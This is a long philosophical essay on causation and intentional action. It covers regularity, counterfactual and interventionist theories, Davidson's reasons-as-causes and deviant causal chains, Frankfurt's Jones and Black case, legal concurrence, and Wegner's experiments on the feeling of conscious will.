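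Mackie's theory of causation has trouble with an example about factory hooters. Russell pointed out in *The Analysis of Mind* (1921) that men leave a factory for dinner when its hooter sounds at twelve, but that hooters in countless other factories also sound at twelve and could equally well be called the cause. In Mackie's version, hooters sound in Manchester at five o'clock, and a moment later workers in London go home. The Manchester hooters obviously don't send them home. But if the hooters sound and nothing has set them off at the wrong time, it must be five o'clock. If everything in London is also working normally, the workers there will leave. The sounding of the Manchester hooters is therefore a non-redundant part of a sufficient condition for the Londoners' departure, which makes it a cause under Mackie's theory.

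The same thing can happen with willing. Suppose that a hidden drive always produces both a conscious willing and, by a separate route, the movement of an arm. An idle thought can also produce the willing, but it never moves the arm. If nobody else lifts the arm and the nerves are sound, there are four possible cases:

| Drive | Idle thought | Conscious willing | Arm rises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
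| Present | Absent | Yes | Yes |
| Present | Present | Yes | Yes |
| Absent | Present | Yes | No |
| Absent | Absent | No | No |

The arm rises whenever there is willing without an idle thought. Neither condition is enough by itself, since the arm doesn't move in the third row, where there is willing, or in the fourth, where there is no idle thought. Mackie's theory therefore implies that the willing causes the arm to rise in the first row, although we set up the example so that the willing does nothing.

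Baumgartner, in *Regularity Theories Reassessed*, defends a repair that Gerd Graßhoff and Michael May proposed in 2001. The repair is to list the sufficient conditions that cover every case in which the arm rises, and then remove any that aren't needed to cover them all. The initial list contains the drive, willing without an idle thought, and another person's lifting the arm. The drive and the other person's lifting together cover every case, so the willing drops out. If we dropped the drive instead, the list would not cover the second row, in which the arm rises although there is an idle thought.

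This gives the right result, but only for someone who already knows about the drive. Scientists unaware of it would keep the willing on their list and attribute the second row to an unknown cause. Baumgartner accepts this, and says that a factor counts as a cause only if it stays on the list no matter how many other factors we add. So even on the repaired theory, we would have to know that there was no hidden drive left to find before we could infer from the regularities that willing moves the arm.

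Mackie suggested a different kind of repair. Roughly, one event is causally prior to another if an agent could have prevented the second by preventing the first. Silencing the hooters in London would keep people there at work, but silencing those in Manchester would not. Mackie did not think his final account of causal priority succeeded, but the two main rivals of the regularity theory both develop a similar idea.

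### What would have happened otherwise

Hume's first definition of a cause is about what always happens. He then restates it "in other words" as "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed." This is a different claim, because it is about what would have happened without the first object.

David Lewis built a theory on the restatement in 1973. One event depends causally on another if both occurred, they are distinct, and the first would not have occurred without the second. A cause is linked to its effect by a chain of one or more such dependences. If the man had not willed the sunrise, the sun would have risen anyway, so his willing was not a cause of it. If a giant mirror in space had kept last night bright, today would still have dawned, so the darkness didn't cause the day. In the case of the arm, the chain may run from the willing through nerves and muscles to the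 movement, even though the woman couldn't name a single nerve.

Lewis's theory also fits acts that happen only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the meteor that probably killed the dinosaurs. On a simple regularity theory, the meteor caused the extinction only if similar extinctions followed other such meteors, but it is hard to see why distant events should matter to what this one did. For the same reason, whether a man's plan made him leave a party shouldn't depend on what other people with similar plans do.

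To apply the theory, we need a rule for imagining the case that didn't occur. Suppose we ask, in the hidden-drive example, what would have happened if the woman had not willed to raise her arm. Under Lewis's rule, we keep the past as it was until just before the willing, and then suppose a small departure from the laws of nature that prevents it. The drive is still there, so the arm rises, and the willing was not a cause. If the movement instead comes about through the willing, the arm stays down. The rule also excludes reasoning backwards from the missing willing to its causes. In the hidden-drive example, that reasoning would lead us to conclude that the drive was absent too, so the arm would have stayed down and the willing would count as a cause.

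Lewis's theory gives the correct answer for each model once we know which model is true. But it gives us no way to find out which one is, since we can't observe what would have happened if the woman hadn't willed the movement.

James Woodward's interventionist theory, set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003), is closer to experimental practice. One factor causes another if, in some circumstances, an intervention on the first would change the second or its probability. The intervention must meet the conditions that rule out side effects and common causes. It doesn't have to work in all circumstances, so the palsied man is not a counterexample to the claim that willing causes arms to rise. Nor does it have to be something humans can do. If it did, volcanic eruptions on Saturn could have no causes or effects, as Baumgartner points out in criticising theories based on manipulation. Baumgartner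 also objects that an intervention is itself a kind of cause, so the theory can't explain causation in terms of anything more basic. This objection is harder to avoid, and Woodward accepts it. He wants to explain how causal claims are related to one another and to experiments, and the circularity does little harm to that aim.

In the sunrise case, the experiment is to toss a coin each evening to decide whether to give the man a sleeping pill that will keep him in bed past dawn. The sun rises just as reliably whether or not he gets the pill.

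Leibniz's clocks show what an intervention can and can't settle. Suppose we hold back the hand of one clock by five minutes. If the clocks influence each other, as Huygens's pendulums did, the disturbance will affect the second clock too. A craftsman who keeps the second clock in line with the first will set it back by five minutes. But if the clocks agree only because someone built them well, the second will carry on as before. So pre-established harmony differs from its rivals over what would happen if something from outside altered a person's willing. (Leibniz would have denied that anything other than God can do this to a mind.)

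Under occasionalism, if someone changed what a man willed, God would move the man's arm accordingly, so the movement would still depend on the willing. The willing is therefore a cause of the movement by Woodward's and Lewis's standards, even though Malebranche said it has no power of its own. A follower of Malebranche would object that both theories leave out the producing of the effect, which is what Malebranche meant by a cause. Hume would answer that we have no idea what this extra thing is. The dependence may be enough to establish that a person acted because of an intention.

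Hume's palsy resembles an intervention on the nerves that leaves the willing unchanged. When the arm then fails to rise, we learn that the movement depends on the nerves. To test whether it also depends on the willing, we would have to change what the person wills and leave the nerves alone. If we pay a woman ten pounds to raise her arm, it will usually go up, but this doesn't show that her willing caused the movement, because the prospect of money might trigger a hidden drive that produces the willing and the movement separately.

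## Davidson's climber and Frankfurt's Jones

Davidson's Larry wanted both a haircut and a cream soda, but he went to the barber only for the haircut. Wanting the soda also gave him a reason to go, yet he did not go for that reason. Even if we are sure that wants and intentions can move a body, we still need to know what makes one of them the reason for which someone acted.

Davidson answered this in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first paper in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). On his account, someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude, such as a want or a sense of duty, towards actions of a certain kind, and believes that this action is of that kind. Together, the attitude and the belief show what the person saw in the action. Larry also had such an attitude and belief about the soda, but on Davidson's view they were not his reason for going, because they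 did not cause him to go.

Davidson argues for this without claiming to prove it. He points out that "because" has to mean something in "he went because he wanted a haircut", and that we already understand how a cause explains its effect. He thinks we should accept the causal account of the word unless somebody comes up with a better one.

### The dispute over "because"

Many philosophers at the time, under Wittgenstein's influence, denied that reasons are causes. A. I. Melden discussed a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. We understand the movement once we know it is a signal, because we can connect it with the junction ahead and the rules of the road. Melden thought causal explanations were "wholly irrelevant" to this kind of understanding.

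Davidson replies that we can't tell from the setting why the driver raised his arm. He may be approaching a turn and know that he ought to signal and how to do it, yet be waving to someone on the pavement. The setting gives him a reason to raise his arm, but that may not be why he raised it. Redescribing an event also doesn't rule out a causal explanation. A doctor who calls an injury a burn redescribes it by saying what caused it.

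Melden also argued that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, and that a reason is not logically distinct from the action it explains. Sayre-McCord (1989), in *Functional Explanations and Reasons as Causes*, sets out the reasoning. If a woman wants something more than anything that competes with it, and believes that sneaking out is the best way to get it, it seems to follow from the meaning of the words that she sneaks out. Hume held that no effect follows from its cause by logic alone, so on this argument the want and the belief can't be the cause.

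Davidson answers that logic connects descriptions, while causation connects the events we describe. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic, but something still caused the fire. Sayre-McCord finds this answer incomplete, because if a wish causes a movement because of its physical properties, it is hard to see why it matters what the wish was for. His own answer is that things we define partly by their effects can still cause those effects. For example, we define poison by its harmful effects, and it does cause them.

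Anscombe's objection, according to the New World Encyclopedia's *Action (philosophy)*, was that the cause of an action would have to be whatever the person would mention if asked what produced it. A man who has just yelled might mention a burning irritation or the sight of a mangy dog, but hardly an intention. Davidson thinks she is looking for the wrong kind of event. At some moment the driver noticed that his turn was coming up. He felt no pang or prod, but noticing was a mental event, and together with his standing wish to arrive safely it could cause him to raise his arm.

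The more serious disagreement is about how people know their own reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies Anscombe's idea of practical knowledge as the basis of the most important rival to causal theories. A woman making tea usually knows what she is doing, and why, without watching herself, whereas we normally learn about causes by observation. Davidson agrees that people rarely need evidence about their own reasons, but he thinks they can be mistaken about those reasons. A man who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and he may be wrong about which motive made him do it. If he can be mistaken, there must be a fact about his motive that his sincere answer doesn't settle.

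Another objection, from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, is that if a man hands over his wallet because someone threatened him, it doesn't follow that he would do so again in the same circumstances, as it would if his action fell under a law. Davidson replies that we can also see that a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. He thinks a law does cover the case, but it may be a law of physics or neurology that doesn't mention rocks or reasons. This answers the objection, but it also invites Sayre-McCord's complaint that the content of the wish no longer matters.

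Opponents of the causal view have their own difficulty when several motives fit the same behaviour. Sayre-McCord, adapting an example of Daniel Dennett's, imagines a respected art critic and dealer who praises a mediocre painting by his son. The critic may like the painting and would like it whoever had painted it. He may like it because love has blinded him to its faults. Or he may know how bad it is and want to sell it so that he won't have to support his son. Someone who thinks that a motive is whatever makes a coherent story of the behaviour has three coherent stories and no way to choose between them. For a causal theorist, at most one of them correctly describes what led the critic to speak, even if nobody can find out which. By 2007, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy called it the dominant view that reasons explain actions causally in some way.

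### The climber

In 1963, Davidson hoped that someone would find a full set of conditions for acting intentionally. He gave up that hope ten years later, in "Freedom to Act", because of the following case.

A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His want and his belief gave him a reason to loosen his hold and also caused it to loosen, and without them he would have kept hold of the rope. But he did not drop the man intentionally.

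Davidson considers adding a step in which the climber's want and belief first produce a want to loosen his hold, but he points out that we would then have to ask how this new want loosened it. The problem also remains if the climber has settled on dropping the man rather than only wanting to. Suppose he decides to let go on the count of three, and at "two" he is so horrified by his decision that his hand goes slack. He intended to let go, and the intention made him lose his grip, but he didn't let go on purpose.

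Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, in which the intention causes the intended event by a route that does not make the event an intentional action. The tests of the previous section don't detect the deviance, because if an experimenter had prevented the climber's wish, the other man would still be on the rope.

A causal chain can also go wrong after the body has moved. Davidson borrows an example from Daniel Bennett in which a man shoots at someone and misses badly, but the shot stampedes some wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. David Armstrong had proposed that the effect must come about roughly as the agent had reasoned that it would: he pulls the trigger, the gun fires, the bullet flies and the victim dies. The gunman's reasoning didn't include the pigs. Armstrong's rule needs the word "roughly" because a man who aims at the heart and hits the neck has still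 killed intentionally, but it doesn't specify how large a departure is too large. Davidson wasn't sure whether anyone could solve this problem, whereas he thought the problem of what happens inside the climber was insurmountable.

In an example Roderick Chisholm published in 1966, things go wrong both inside and outside the agent. A nephew wants to inherit a fortune and believes he will if he kills his uncle. This agitates him so much that he drives too fast and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In many retellings, he is on his way to commit the murder when this happens.

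### Attempts to say what the right way is

Davidson said that an action is intentional only if the agent's attitudes cause it "in the right way". Others have tried to say what that way is.

Myles Brand and others require the intention to be the proximate cause of the movement, with nothing in between. The climber's nerves come in between, so his case no longer counts as an intentional action. But suppose that his decision to let go sets off a spasm in the nerves to his hand directly, without frightening him at all. He still doesn't let go on purpose. A defender can object that the spasm is itself something in between. So, however, are the ordinary signals in nerves and muscles that lie between any intention and any movement, and the defender would have to explain why those are acceptable and the spasm is not. That was the original question. (The requirement also does nothing about the pigs,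 because the gunman's intention moved his trigger finger in the usual way.)

Another approach is to check whether the movement depends on the content of the plan. If the climber had planned to let go with only his left hand, or to open his fingers one at a time, his nervousness would have loosened his grip in the same way. When someone lets go deliberately, the movement changes with the plan. This test also handles the spasm.

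Christopher Peacocke, who developed a version of this idea in 1979, also described a problem case for it. A patient's brain can no longer move his body. A neurophysiologist reads from the brain what the patient intends, and each time decides to stimulate the nerves to produce that movement. If the patient had intended to raise the other arm, the other arm would have gone up. The movement matches the plan in every detail, yet it seems wrong to say that the patient raised his arm, because someone else decided whether it rose. We could rule out the case by excluding causal chains that run through another person's decisions. But if a machine did the same job as accurately, most of us would probably say that the patient had a very good prosthesis, and it isn't obvious why the two cases should differ.

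McDonnell, in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, argues that three well-known examples break Stephen Yablo's general rule that a cause should be proportional to its effect. If a pigeon pecks at anything red and we show it a scarlet card, it pecks because the card is red, and "because the card is scarlet" is too specific. Similarly, one might say that the climber's wish to drop the man is too specific to be the cause, because any equally alarming thought would have loosened his grip. Proportionality is close to the idea of sensitivity, and Peacocke's patient is again a problem for it, because his intention is exactly as specific as the movement that follows.

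In 1978 Harry Frankfurt suggested that philosophers should ask whether the agent guides a movement while it is happening, rather than how it began. A driver coasting downhill may be doing nothing because he is satisfied with the car's speed and direction, but he is still guiding the car because he is ready to brake or steer. The climber has no such control over his hand. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, takes up this idea and argues that we should stop trying to rescue causal theories and start from the intuition that agency is a matter of control.

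Some intentional movements are over too quickly for anyone to guide them. The psychologist Karl Lashley observed in 1951 that a musician's finger strokes may reach sixteen a second, which he thought was too fast for the sensation of one stroke to control the next. The musician can be said to guide the passage as a whole, but a single snap of the fingers isn't part of a longer performance that the person could guide. It is also hard to say what guidance is. If the thought of an accident makes the driver's leg jerk and his foot hits the brake, the car slows down as he wanted, but he hasn't guided it. So we would need to say that the correction must come from the driver's aims in the right way.

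Davidson thought that trying to specify the right way was hopeless. Keil defends him in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* and finds a valuable insight in what he calls Davidson's defeatism. The failed definitions can still help an observer, though. Suppose a third climber shouts, "Wait, I can reach him!" A climber who is letting go deliberately, because he sees no other way to save himself, will probably tighten his grip again, but one whose hand has gone slack from fright can't, even if he now wants to. The shout can therefore help an observer distinguish two climbers who looked the same a second earlier, though it won't settle every case.

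### The guilty mind and the guilty act

Courts have to decide such cases without an agreed definition. For most serious crimes, the prosecution must prove a guilty act, a guilty mind, and concurrence between them. Concurrence is partly a matter of timing. If a driver accidentally kills a pedestrian and is then delighted to learn that the victim was his enemy, he has not committed murder, because, like Nietzsche's wrestler, he came to want the outcome only after it happened.

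But Chisholm's nephew, at least if he is on his way to commit the murder, has a guilty mind when his car hits his uncle. So the rule must require more than a guilty mind and an act occurring together. The California Penal Code requires a "union, or joint operation of act and intent", and the usual reading is that the intent must set the act in motion. The nephew may be guilty of a crime for how he drove, but he has not committed the murder he was planning.

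*Thabo Meli v The Queen* (1954) shows how hard the rule can be to apply. Several men in Basutoland, now Lesotho, planned to kill another man and make his death look like an accident. They gave him beer in a hut and hit him over the head. Thinking he was dead, they rolled him over a low cliff, but he was still alive and died of exposure at the bottom. The defence argued that the men intended to kill him when they hit him, but the blow didn't kill him, and that they had no intention to kill when they left him at the foot of the cliff, because they thought he was already dead. The Privy Council in London upheld their murder convictions, holding that one could not divide up what was really one series of acts.

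The victim died in a way nobody had planned, so this is a deviant chain of a sort. But it is much less deviant than the nephew's, because the men had also planned to get rid of the body. They were following their plan as much at the cliff as in the hut, and were wrong only about which part of it would kill him.

The concurrence rule is less helpful when the intent clearly causes the act and something unexpected happens afterwards. In *Deviant Causation and the Law*, Bernstein discusses a variant of Bennett's gunman case in which a missed shot startles some water buffalo that trample the victim. Lawyers usually begin by asking whether the victim would have died without the act. The victim would not have, so the shot passes this test. Bernstein argues that such cases show that several key legal concepts are underspecified.

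### How people judge deviant cases

Quillien and German (2021), in *A simple definition of 'intentionally'*, looked at whether ordinary people share the philosophers' verdicts. In a study based on Chisholm's example, 201 participants read about Alice, who hates Bob and sets off in her car to buy a gun so that she can kill him. Someone steps into the road. In one version Alice sees that it is Bob and accelerates. In the other she doesn't recognise him and brakes too late. Bob dies in both. A later study with 263 participants described an office where employees have chips in their heads. In one version the air conditioning comes on when an employee makes a request in his head, and in the other the chip simply detects that he would like the room to be cooler. Participants rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 7, and the averages were as follows:

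| Story | The agent did it intentionally | It happened because the agent wanted it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alice recognises Bob and accelerates | 6.78 | 6.17 |
| Alice brakes too late | 2.76 | 3.48 |
| Employee makes a request in his head | 5.26 | 5.22 |
| Chip detects what the employee wants | 3.15 | 4.64 |

Alice's wish to kill Bob was necessary for his death in both versions, because she would not have been driving without it. Yet people who read the second version were reluctant to say that the wish caused his death. Quillien and German explain this by arguing that people think of causation as a matter of degree. When we ask what caused something, we imagine other ways events could easily have gone, and a cause seems strong if the effect accompanies it in most of them. Bob could easily have crossed the road a minute later and survived, even though Alice would still have wanted him dead.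 If this is right, some deviant chains seem deviant because people don't regard the wish as much of a cause.

But the two stories about Alice differ in more than the causal route. In the first, she makes a new decision when she sees Bob. In the second, she brakes, so she is trying not to hit the person in front of her. That would be a good reason to say she didn't kill him intentionally, even if people thought her wish was a strong cause.

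The chips are a better comparison with the climber. When the chip detected the wish by itself, people tended to agree that the wish had cooled the room, but not that the employee had cooled it intentionally. So a strong causal link isn't enough for them, and it also seems to matter that the effect came through a decision. They were quite willing to accept a machine as part of the causal chain once the employee had made a request. This somewhat supports treating Peacocke's patient like someone with a prosthesis if a machine moves his arm.

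Moral judgments can affect whether people call an act intentional. Quillien and German cite earlier work by Joshua Knobe about Jake, a poor shot whose hand slips but who hits the bull's-eye by luck. Only 28% of people said that he hit it intentionally, compared with 79% when he was an expert who made a perfect shot. But when Jake kills his aunt with an equally lucky shot, most people say that he killed her intentionally. Quillien and German admit that current models of causal judgment don't clearly predict this. Philosophers who rely on intuitions about cases in which a nephew commits murder may therefore be relying partly on their feelings about murder.

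### Jones and Black

The climber's wish affected what happened, although he did not act on it. *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) describes the opposite case, in which a man acts on his own decision but would have done the same thing anyway.

Frankfurt was attacking the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have avoided it. *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020) points out that excuses such as "I had no choice" seem to appeal to this principle. Frankfurt begins with Jones, who has decided to do something for his own reasons. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does exactly that, and he does it. Jones may be so stubborn that the threat has no effect on him. He may panic, forget his decision and act from fear alone. Or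 he may be a reasonable man who would have given in to the threat, but in fact acts on his earlier decision. This last case is like that of the man at the party, with a threat in place of his host's request. Frankfurt concedes that it would be very hard to know which of these had happened.

Frankfurt then describes a case in which no threat is made. A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather keep this hidden. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind, and will step in only if Jones is going to decide on something else. He might use a threat, a potion or hypnosis, or manipulate Jones's brain directly. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided the action, but Frankfurt thinks he is exactly as responsible for it as if Black had never existed, because Black played no part in bringing it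 about.

This is a case of preemption, in which one cause produces an effect that a backup would otherwise have produced. We can write it as two equations, where *will* is true if Jones decides on the act by himself, *Black* is true if Black steps in, and *act* is true if the act occurs.

*Black* = not *will*

*act* = *will* or *Black*

Each equation gives the causes on the right and the effect on the left. If we substitute the first into the second, we get *act* = *will* or not *will*, which is always true. The act occurs whatever Jones decides. But we can also ask what would happen if Black stayed inactive, as he did in fact:

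| | Will | Black | Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What actually happens | Yes | No | Yes |
| We remove the will and let Black respond | No | Yes | Yes |
| We remove the will and keep Black inactive | No | No | No |

In the second row the act survives the loss of the will, so it does not depend on the will in the simple sense. In the third row it does depend on it. The third row is the relevant one if we want to know what produced the act, because Black did nothing, and a fair test of the process that actually took place shouldn't start up another one. (The equations simplify Frankfurt's story a little. His Black goes by a sign that comes before the decision, such as a twitch in Jones's face. If something erased the decision after Black had looked for the twitch and relaxed, the act wouldn't occur. The equations assume that Black can respond to the decision itself before it is too late.)

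Simple dependence is therefore not sufficient for acting from an intention, because the climber's loss of grip depended on his wish, or in the other version on his decision, but he didn't let go intentionally. It isn't necessary either, because Jones acts on his decision even though his act doesn't depend on it. Testing for dependence with the backup kept inactive gives the right answer about Jones, but it doesn't help with the climber, who has no backup. The problem in his case is how the wish or decision caused him to lose his grip, and we still need something like sensitivity or guidance to deal with it.

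An observer who only counted would misjudge the role of Jones's will. If Jones decides to act on 50 of 100 occasions and Black steps in on the other 50, the act occurs all 100 times and is uncorrelated with Jones's will. Comparing days gives the same pattern for Nietzsche's man at sunrise, because the sun rises whether or not he wills it. Preventing the willing doesn't distinguish the cases either, because the sun still rises and Black makes Jones act. The cases differ only when we remove the willing and keep everything else as it actually was. The sun still rises because the earth is still turning, but Jones doesn't act, because Black stays idle, as he was when Jones decided to act.

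If Black is sometimes asleep, some of the will's influence shows up in the counts, but they understate it. Suppose he sleeps through one occasion in ten, whatever Jones is thinking. The act then occurs on all 50 occasions when Jones wills it and on 45 of the 50 when he doesn't, a difference of only 10 percentage points. On the 10 occasions when Black is asleep, it occurs on all 5 when Jones wills it and on none of the 5 when he doesn't.

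Removing a motive while keeping everything else as it was does not always show whether that motive caused the act. Frankfurt mentions that the threatened Jones might have acted on two motives, his decision and his fear, each of which was enough by itself. If we remove either one and keep the other, the act still occurs, so the test implies that neither caused the act. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definitions of causation let us test the decision with the fear removed, even though the fear was present. Allowing us to change anything we liked would produce too many causes, so these definitions restrict what we can change, but there is no general agreement about the restrictions.

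Ordinary speakers don't seem to require simple dependence either. Quillien and German described a two-person committee in which one vote was enough to approve a professor's request for new computers. Both members voted in favour, so neither vote was necessary on its own. Participants still tended to agree that each member had intentionally given her the computers, with average ratings of 5.39 out of 7 for the member who usually voted yes and 4.83 for the one who usually voted no.

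Davidson replied to Frankfurt that even if Jones would have done the same thing anyway, he would not have done it intentionally, so something does depend on him. This works if Black would have pushed Jones's arm, but not if Black would have threatened him, since people who give in to threats act intentionally. Jones would still not have acted on this particular decision without having made it, but that is true of any decision, including one that had no effect.

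*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes another reply: Black needs some prior sign that Jones is about to decide otherwise, and Jones could have given that sign or not. On this view, Jones keeps a "flicker of freedom". It is hard to say whether a flicker is enough for moral responsibility, especially if the sign is a twitch that Jones can't control. The reply is more useful for working out what caused the act, because Black can't take over without doing something. If Black made no threat, gave Jones no potion and didn't tamper with his brain, then Black did not produce the act.

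Black is also a problem for philosophers who deny that reasons are causes. Some of them explain why Mary eats asparagus by asking what she would have done if it had been unhealthy or had tasted bad. If her father would have made her eat it anyway, she would still have eaten it in both cases, and they would find no reason for what she did. To discover why she ate it, they would have to ask what she would have done if her father had been absent.

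## The I Spy experiment: feeling that one meant a movement someone else made

An observer who can't tell whether Black stepped in could ask Frankfurt's Jones whether he decided for himself, but his answer is useful only if people can tell which of their acts came from their own intentions. In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), the psychologists Wegner and Wheatley argued that people can't directly perceive their intentions causing their acts. On their theory, we feel that we have willed an act when we interpret one of our own thoughts as its cause. We make this judgment much as we judge that one billiard ball has set another moving, and we can get it wrong.

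Wegner and Wheatley ask us to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day. We think that a particular limb is about to move, and it does. We look away and back, the same thing happens again, and we begin to feel that we are moving the limb. The feeling would disappear if the limb moved before we thought of it, if something else moved instead, or if we noticed a lumberjack moving it. Wegner and Wheatley conclude that a thought feels like the cause of an act if it comes just before the act (priority), matches it (consistency) and is the only apparent cause (exclusivity).

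Nietzsche's man at sunrise meets the priority and consistency conditions if he speaks just before the sun appears. He fails the exclusivity condition because everyone knows that the earth's rotation causes the sunrise. If he had never heard of this, the theory implies that he might sincerely feel he was raising the sun.

The theory also implies that planning an act well in advance adds little to the feeling of having willed it. If a woman thinks of tipping soup over her boss's head, forgets about it, and then does it some days later at a dinner party, Wegner and Wheatley think she is unlikely to feel that she willed it. They guess that for an act to feel willed, the thought can't come more than about three seconds before it, or thirty at the most. Three seconds is roughly how long people see an ambiguous drawing in one way before it flips, and thirty is about how long they can remember something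 without repeating it to themselves.

If this is right, the feeling of will depends on the thought and the act, but not on whether the thought produced the act. Wegner and Wheatley suppose that unconscious processes produce both, which is close to the earlier-state model. They leave open whether the processes that produce the thought also affect those that produce the act, since the person would feel the same either way.

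### Stopping on the swan

The I Spy experiment tested the theory by trying to make people feel that they had willed something another person did. The idea came from the Ouija board, where several people rest their fingers on a pointer that seems to move by itself.

Fifty-one students at the University of Virginia took part. Each sat across a small table from a confederate of the experimenters posing as another student. Both put their fingertips on a 12-centimetre square board mounted on a computer mouse and moved it together in slow circles. This moved a cursor over a picture of about 50 small toys from the book *I Spy*.

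Both wore headphones. After about 30 seconds of circling, the student heard ten seconds of music, which was the signal to stop the mouse. The student also heard words such as "swan", which the experimenters passed off as a mild distraction. The confederate heard instructions, though the student believed the confederate was hearing similar music and different words. On most trials, the confederate let the student decide where to stop. On four trials, a voice named an object and counted down to the moment when the confederate had to stop the cursor on it.

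On those four trials, the student heard the object's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the forced stop, or 1 second after it. After every stop, the student marked a line that ran from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", and the experimenters converted the mark to a percentage.

On average, students rated the forced stops 52% intended and the stops they were free to make themselves 56%. They rated forced stops higher when the word came 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or 1 second after. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias puts the rise at only about 15 percentage points, from 45% to 60%, in *Agency, authorship, and illusion* (2005). A test for a rise followed by a fall gave F(1,47) = 5.00, which compares the variation that such a curve explains with the variation it leaves unexplained. If timing made no difference,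 a value that high would occur by chance about three times in a hundred.

Students who had just heard "swan" might have steered towards the swan themselves. To check this, Wegner and Wheatley looked at the unforced stops. When the word named an object in the picture, students stopped an average of 7.60 centimetres from it. When the word named something that wasn't in the picture, the average distance to the objects was 7.83 centimetres. This difference could easily be due to chance, so they concluded that students were unlikely to have helped with the forced stops.

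### How good is the evidence?

The confederate could not always force the stop, for example because the cursor was too far from the object. Wegner and Wheatley left out those trials and any in which the cursor ended up closer to a different object. This left only 27 to 40 usable ratings from the 51 students at each of the four timings, and only eight students had a usable rating at all four.

The statistical model used to handle the gaps assumes that ratings are missing at random, which may not be true. A stop on the swan is easier to force if the student is already drifting towards it, and a student who has just heard "swan" may be more likely to drift that way. The usable ratings would then come disproportionately from trials in which the student really had helped. The check on unforced stops doesn't rule this out, because the confederate wasn't steering on those trials, and a student who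 wouldn't head for the swan alone might still go along with a partner who was heading there.

Students also said afterwards that they had often searched the picture for the objects they heard named. A student who was looking at the swan when the cursor reached it may have felt that she meant to stop there partly because she had just found the swan. Wegner and Wheatley accept that their data don't show which effect of hearing the word produced the feeling.

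The ratings are hard to interpret. The philosopher Sven Walter, whom Reimer (2020) quotes in *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis*, pointed out that a stop that felt intended should get a rating of 100, not 56. The students were apparently unsure even about the stops they were free to make. So the experiment shows that they could barely tell their own stops from the confederate's, not that they were convinced they had made the confederate's stops.

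Reimer thinks the students were unsure because they were doing something together. Two people who move a board in circles constantly respond to each other's pushes, and neither can tell exactly how much each of them contributes. He argues that the students were estimating how much their own hands had moved the mouse, not whether their thoughts had moved it, so any mistake they made was about what their hands had done.

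This explains the middling ratings well, but it doesn't explain why they changed with the timing of the word. Hearing "swan" a second before the stop shouldn't give a student any information about how hard she pushed. Reimer could say that the word made the student push harder, or that it made her overestimate her push. On the second explanation, a thought that comes just before a movement still makes the movement seem more like one's own, which is a large part of what Wegner and Wheatley claimed.

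### Another person's hands

Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman, in *Vicarious Agency* (2004), studied timing in a setting where it was clear who was moving. A student stood in front of a mirror in a smock, with both arms hidden under it. A helper stood behind and reached forward through the sleeves, so that the helper's gloved hands appeared in the mirror where the student's hands should have been. The helper then followed recorded instructions, such as to wave or make the OK sign. Afterwards the student rated, from 1 to 7, how much control they had felt over the hands and how far they had consciously willed the movements.

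In the first experiment, students who heard the instructions along with the helper gave an average rating of 3.00, compared with 2.05 for those who heard nothing. A later experiment with 123 students varied the timing, and also had some students move their own hidden hands:

| What the student heard and did | Average felt control (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- |
| No instructions | 1.82 |
| Instructions 3 seconds before the helper heard them | 2.55 |
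| Instructions at the same time as the helper | 2.02 |
| Instructions 3 seconds after the helper heard them | 1.71 |
| Instructions at the same time, while copying the movement slightly | 2.87 |
| Instructions at the same time, while tapping their legs | 2.32 |

Instructions that came too late made no difference, as the theory predicts. When Wegner and colleagues pooled the four groups, students who heard the instructions in time felt more control. But students who kept still and heard the instructions at the same time as the helper scored barely higher than those who heard nothing, and every average was well below the middle of the scale.

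Ratings like these might reflect a wish to please the experimenter, so another of the experiments also measured the students' skin conductance, which rises with arousal and is hard to fake. The helper snapped a rubber band against their own wrist before and after the movements. At the first snap, all the students reacted about equally. At the second, those who had heard matching instructions reacted as strongly as before, and the others reacted less. However, the strength of the reaction was almost unrelated to how much control a student reported (a correlation of 0.05), so it may reflect sympathy with the hands more than a feeling of moving them.

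A thought that meets the three conditions doesn't seem to be enough for a normal feeling of acting. Nahmias discusses Christina, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks who had lost the sense of where her body was and learned to move again by watching her limbs. Her intentions came before her movements and matched them, and no other cause was apparent, but she said it felt as if something had been scooped out of her. Nahmias also doubts that the conditions are necessary. A guitarist can feel that she is the one playing without thinking about each note beforehand.

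### Acts that people don't recognise as their own

People also make the opposite mistake and attribute their own movements to someone else. Wegner and Wheatley report a study by Wegner and Valerie Fuller, in which each participant rested two fingers on keys marked "yes" and "no" while a confederate's fingers lay on top. The experimenters asked the participant to sense the confederate's unconscious muscle movements and press the keys on the confederate's behalf. The participant then heard easy questions, such as whether Washington, DC, is the capital of the United States, and wrongly believed that the confederate heard them too.

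Participants gave the right answer 87% of the time, while guessing would have got only about half right. The knowledge must have come from them, but they attributed 37% of the influence on the answers to the confederate. Wegner and Wheatley explain this by exclusivity: the confederate's fingers were another plausible cause, so the participants' own thoughts felt less like the cause.

The study was modelled on facilitated communication, in which a helper steadies the hand of someone with a communication disorder at a keyboard. Many helpers firmly believed they were helping the other person to speak, but researchers traced the typing to the helpers themselves. An observer can discover this without relying on the helper's feelings, for instance by showing the two people different pictures. If the typed word names the picture that only the helper saw, the helper chose the word.

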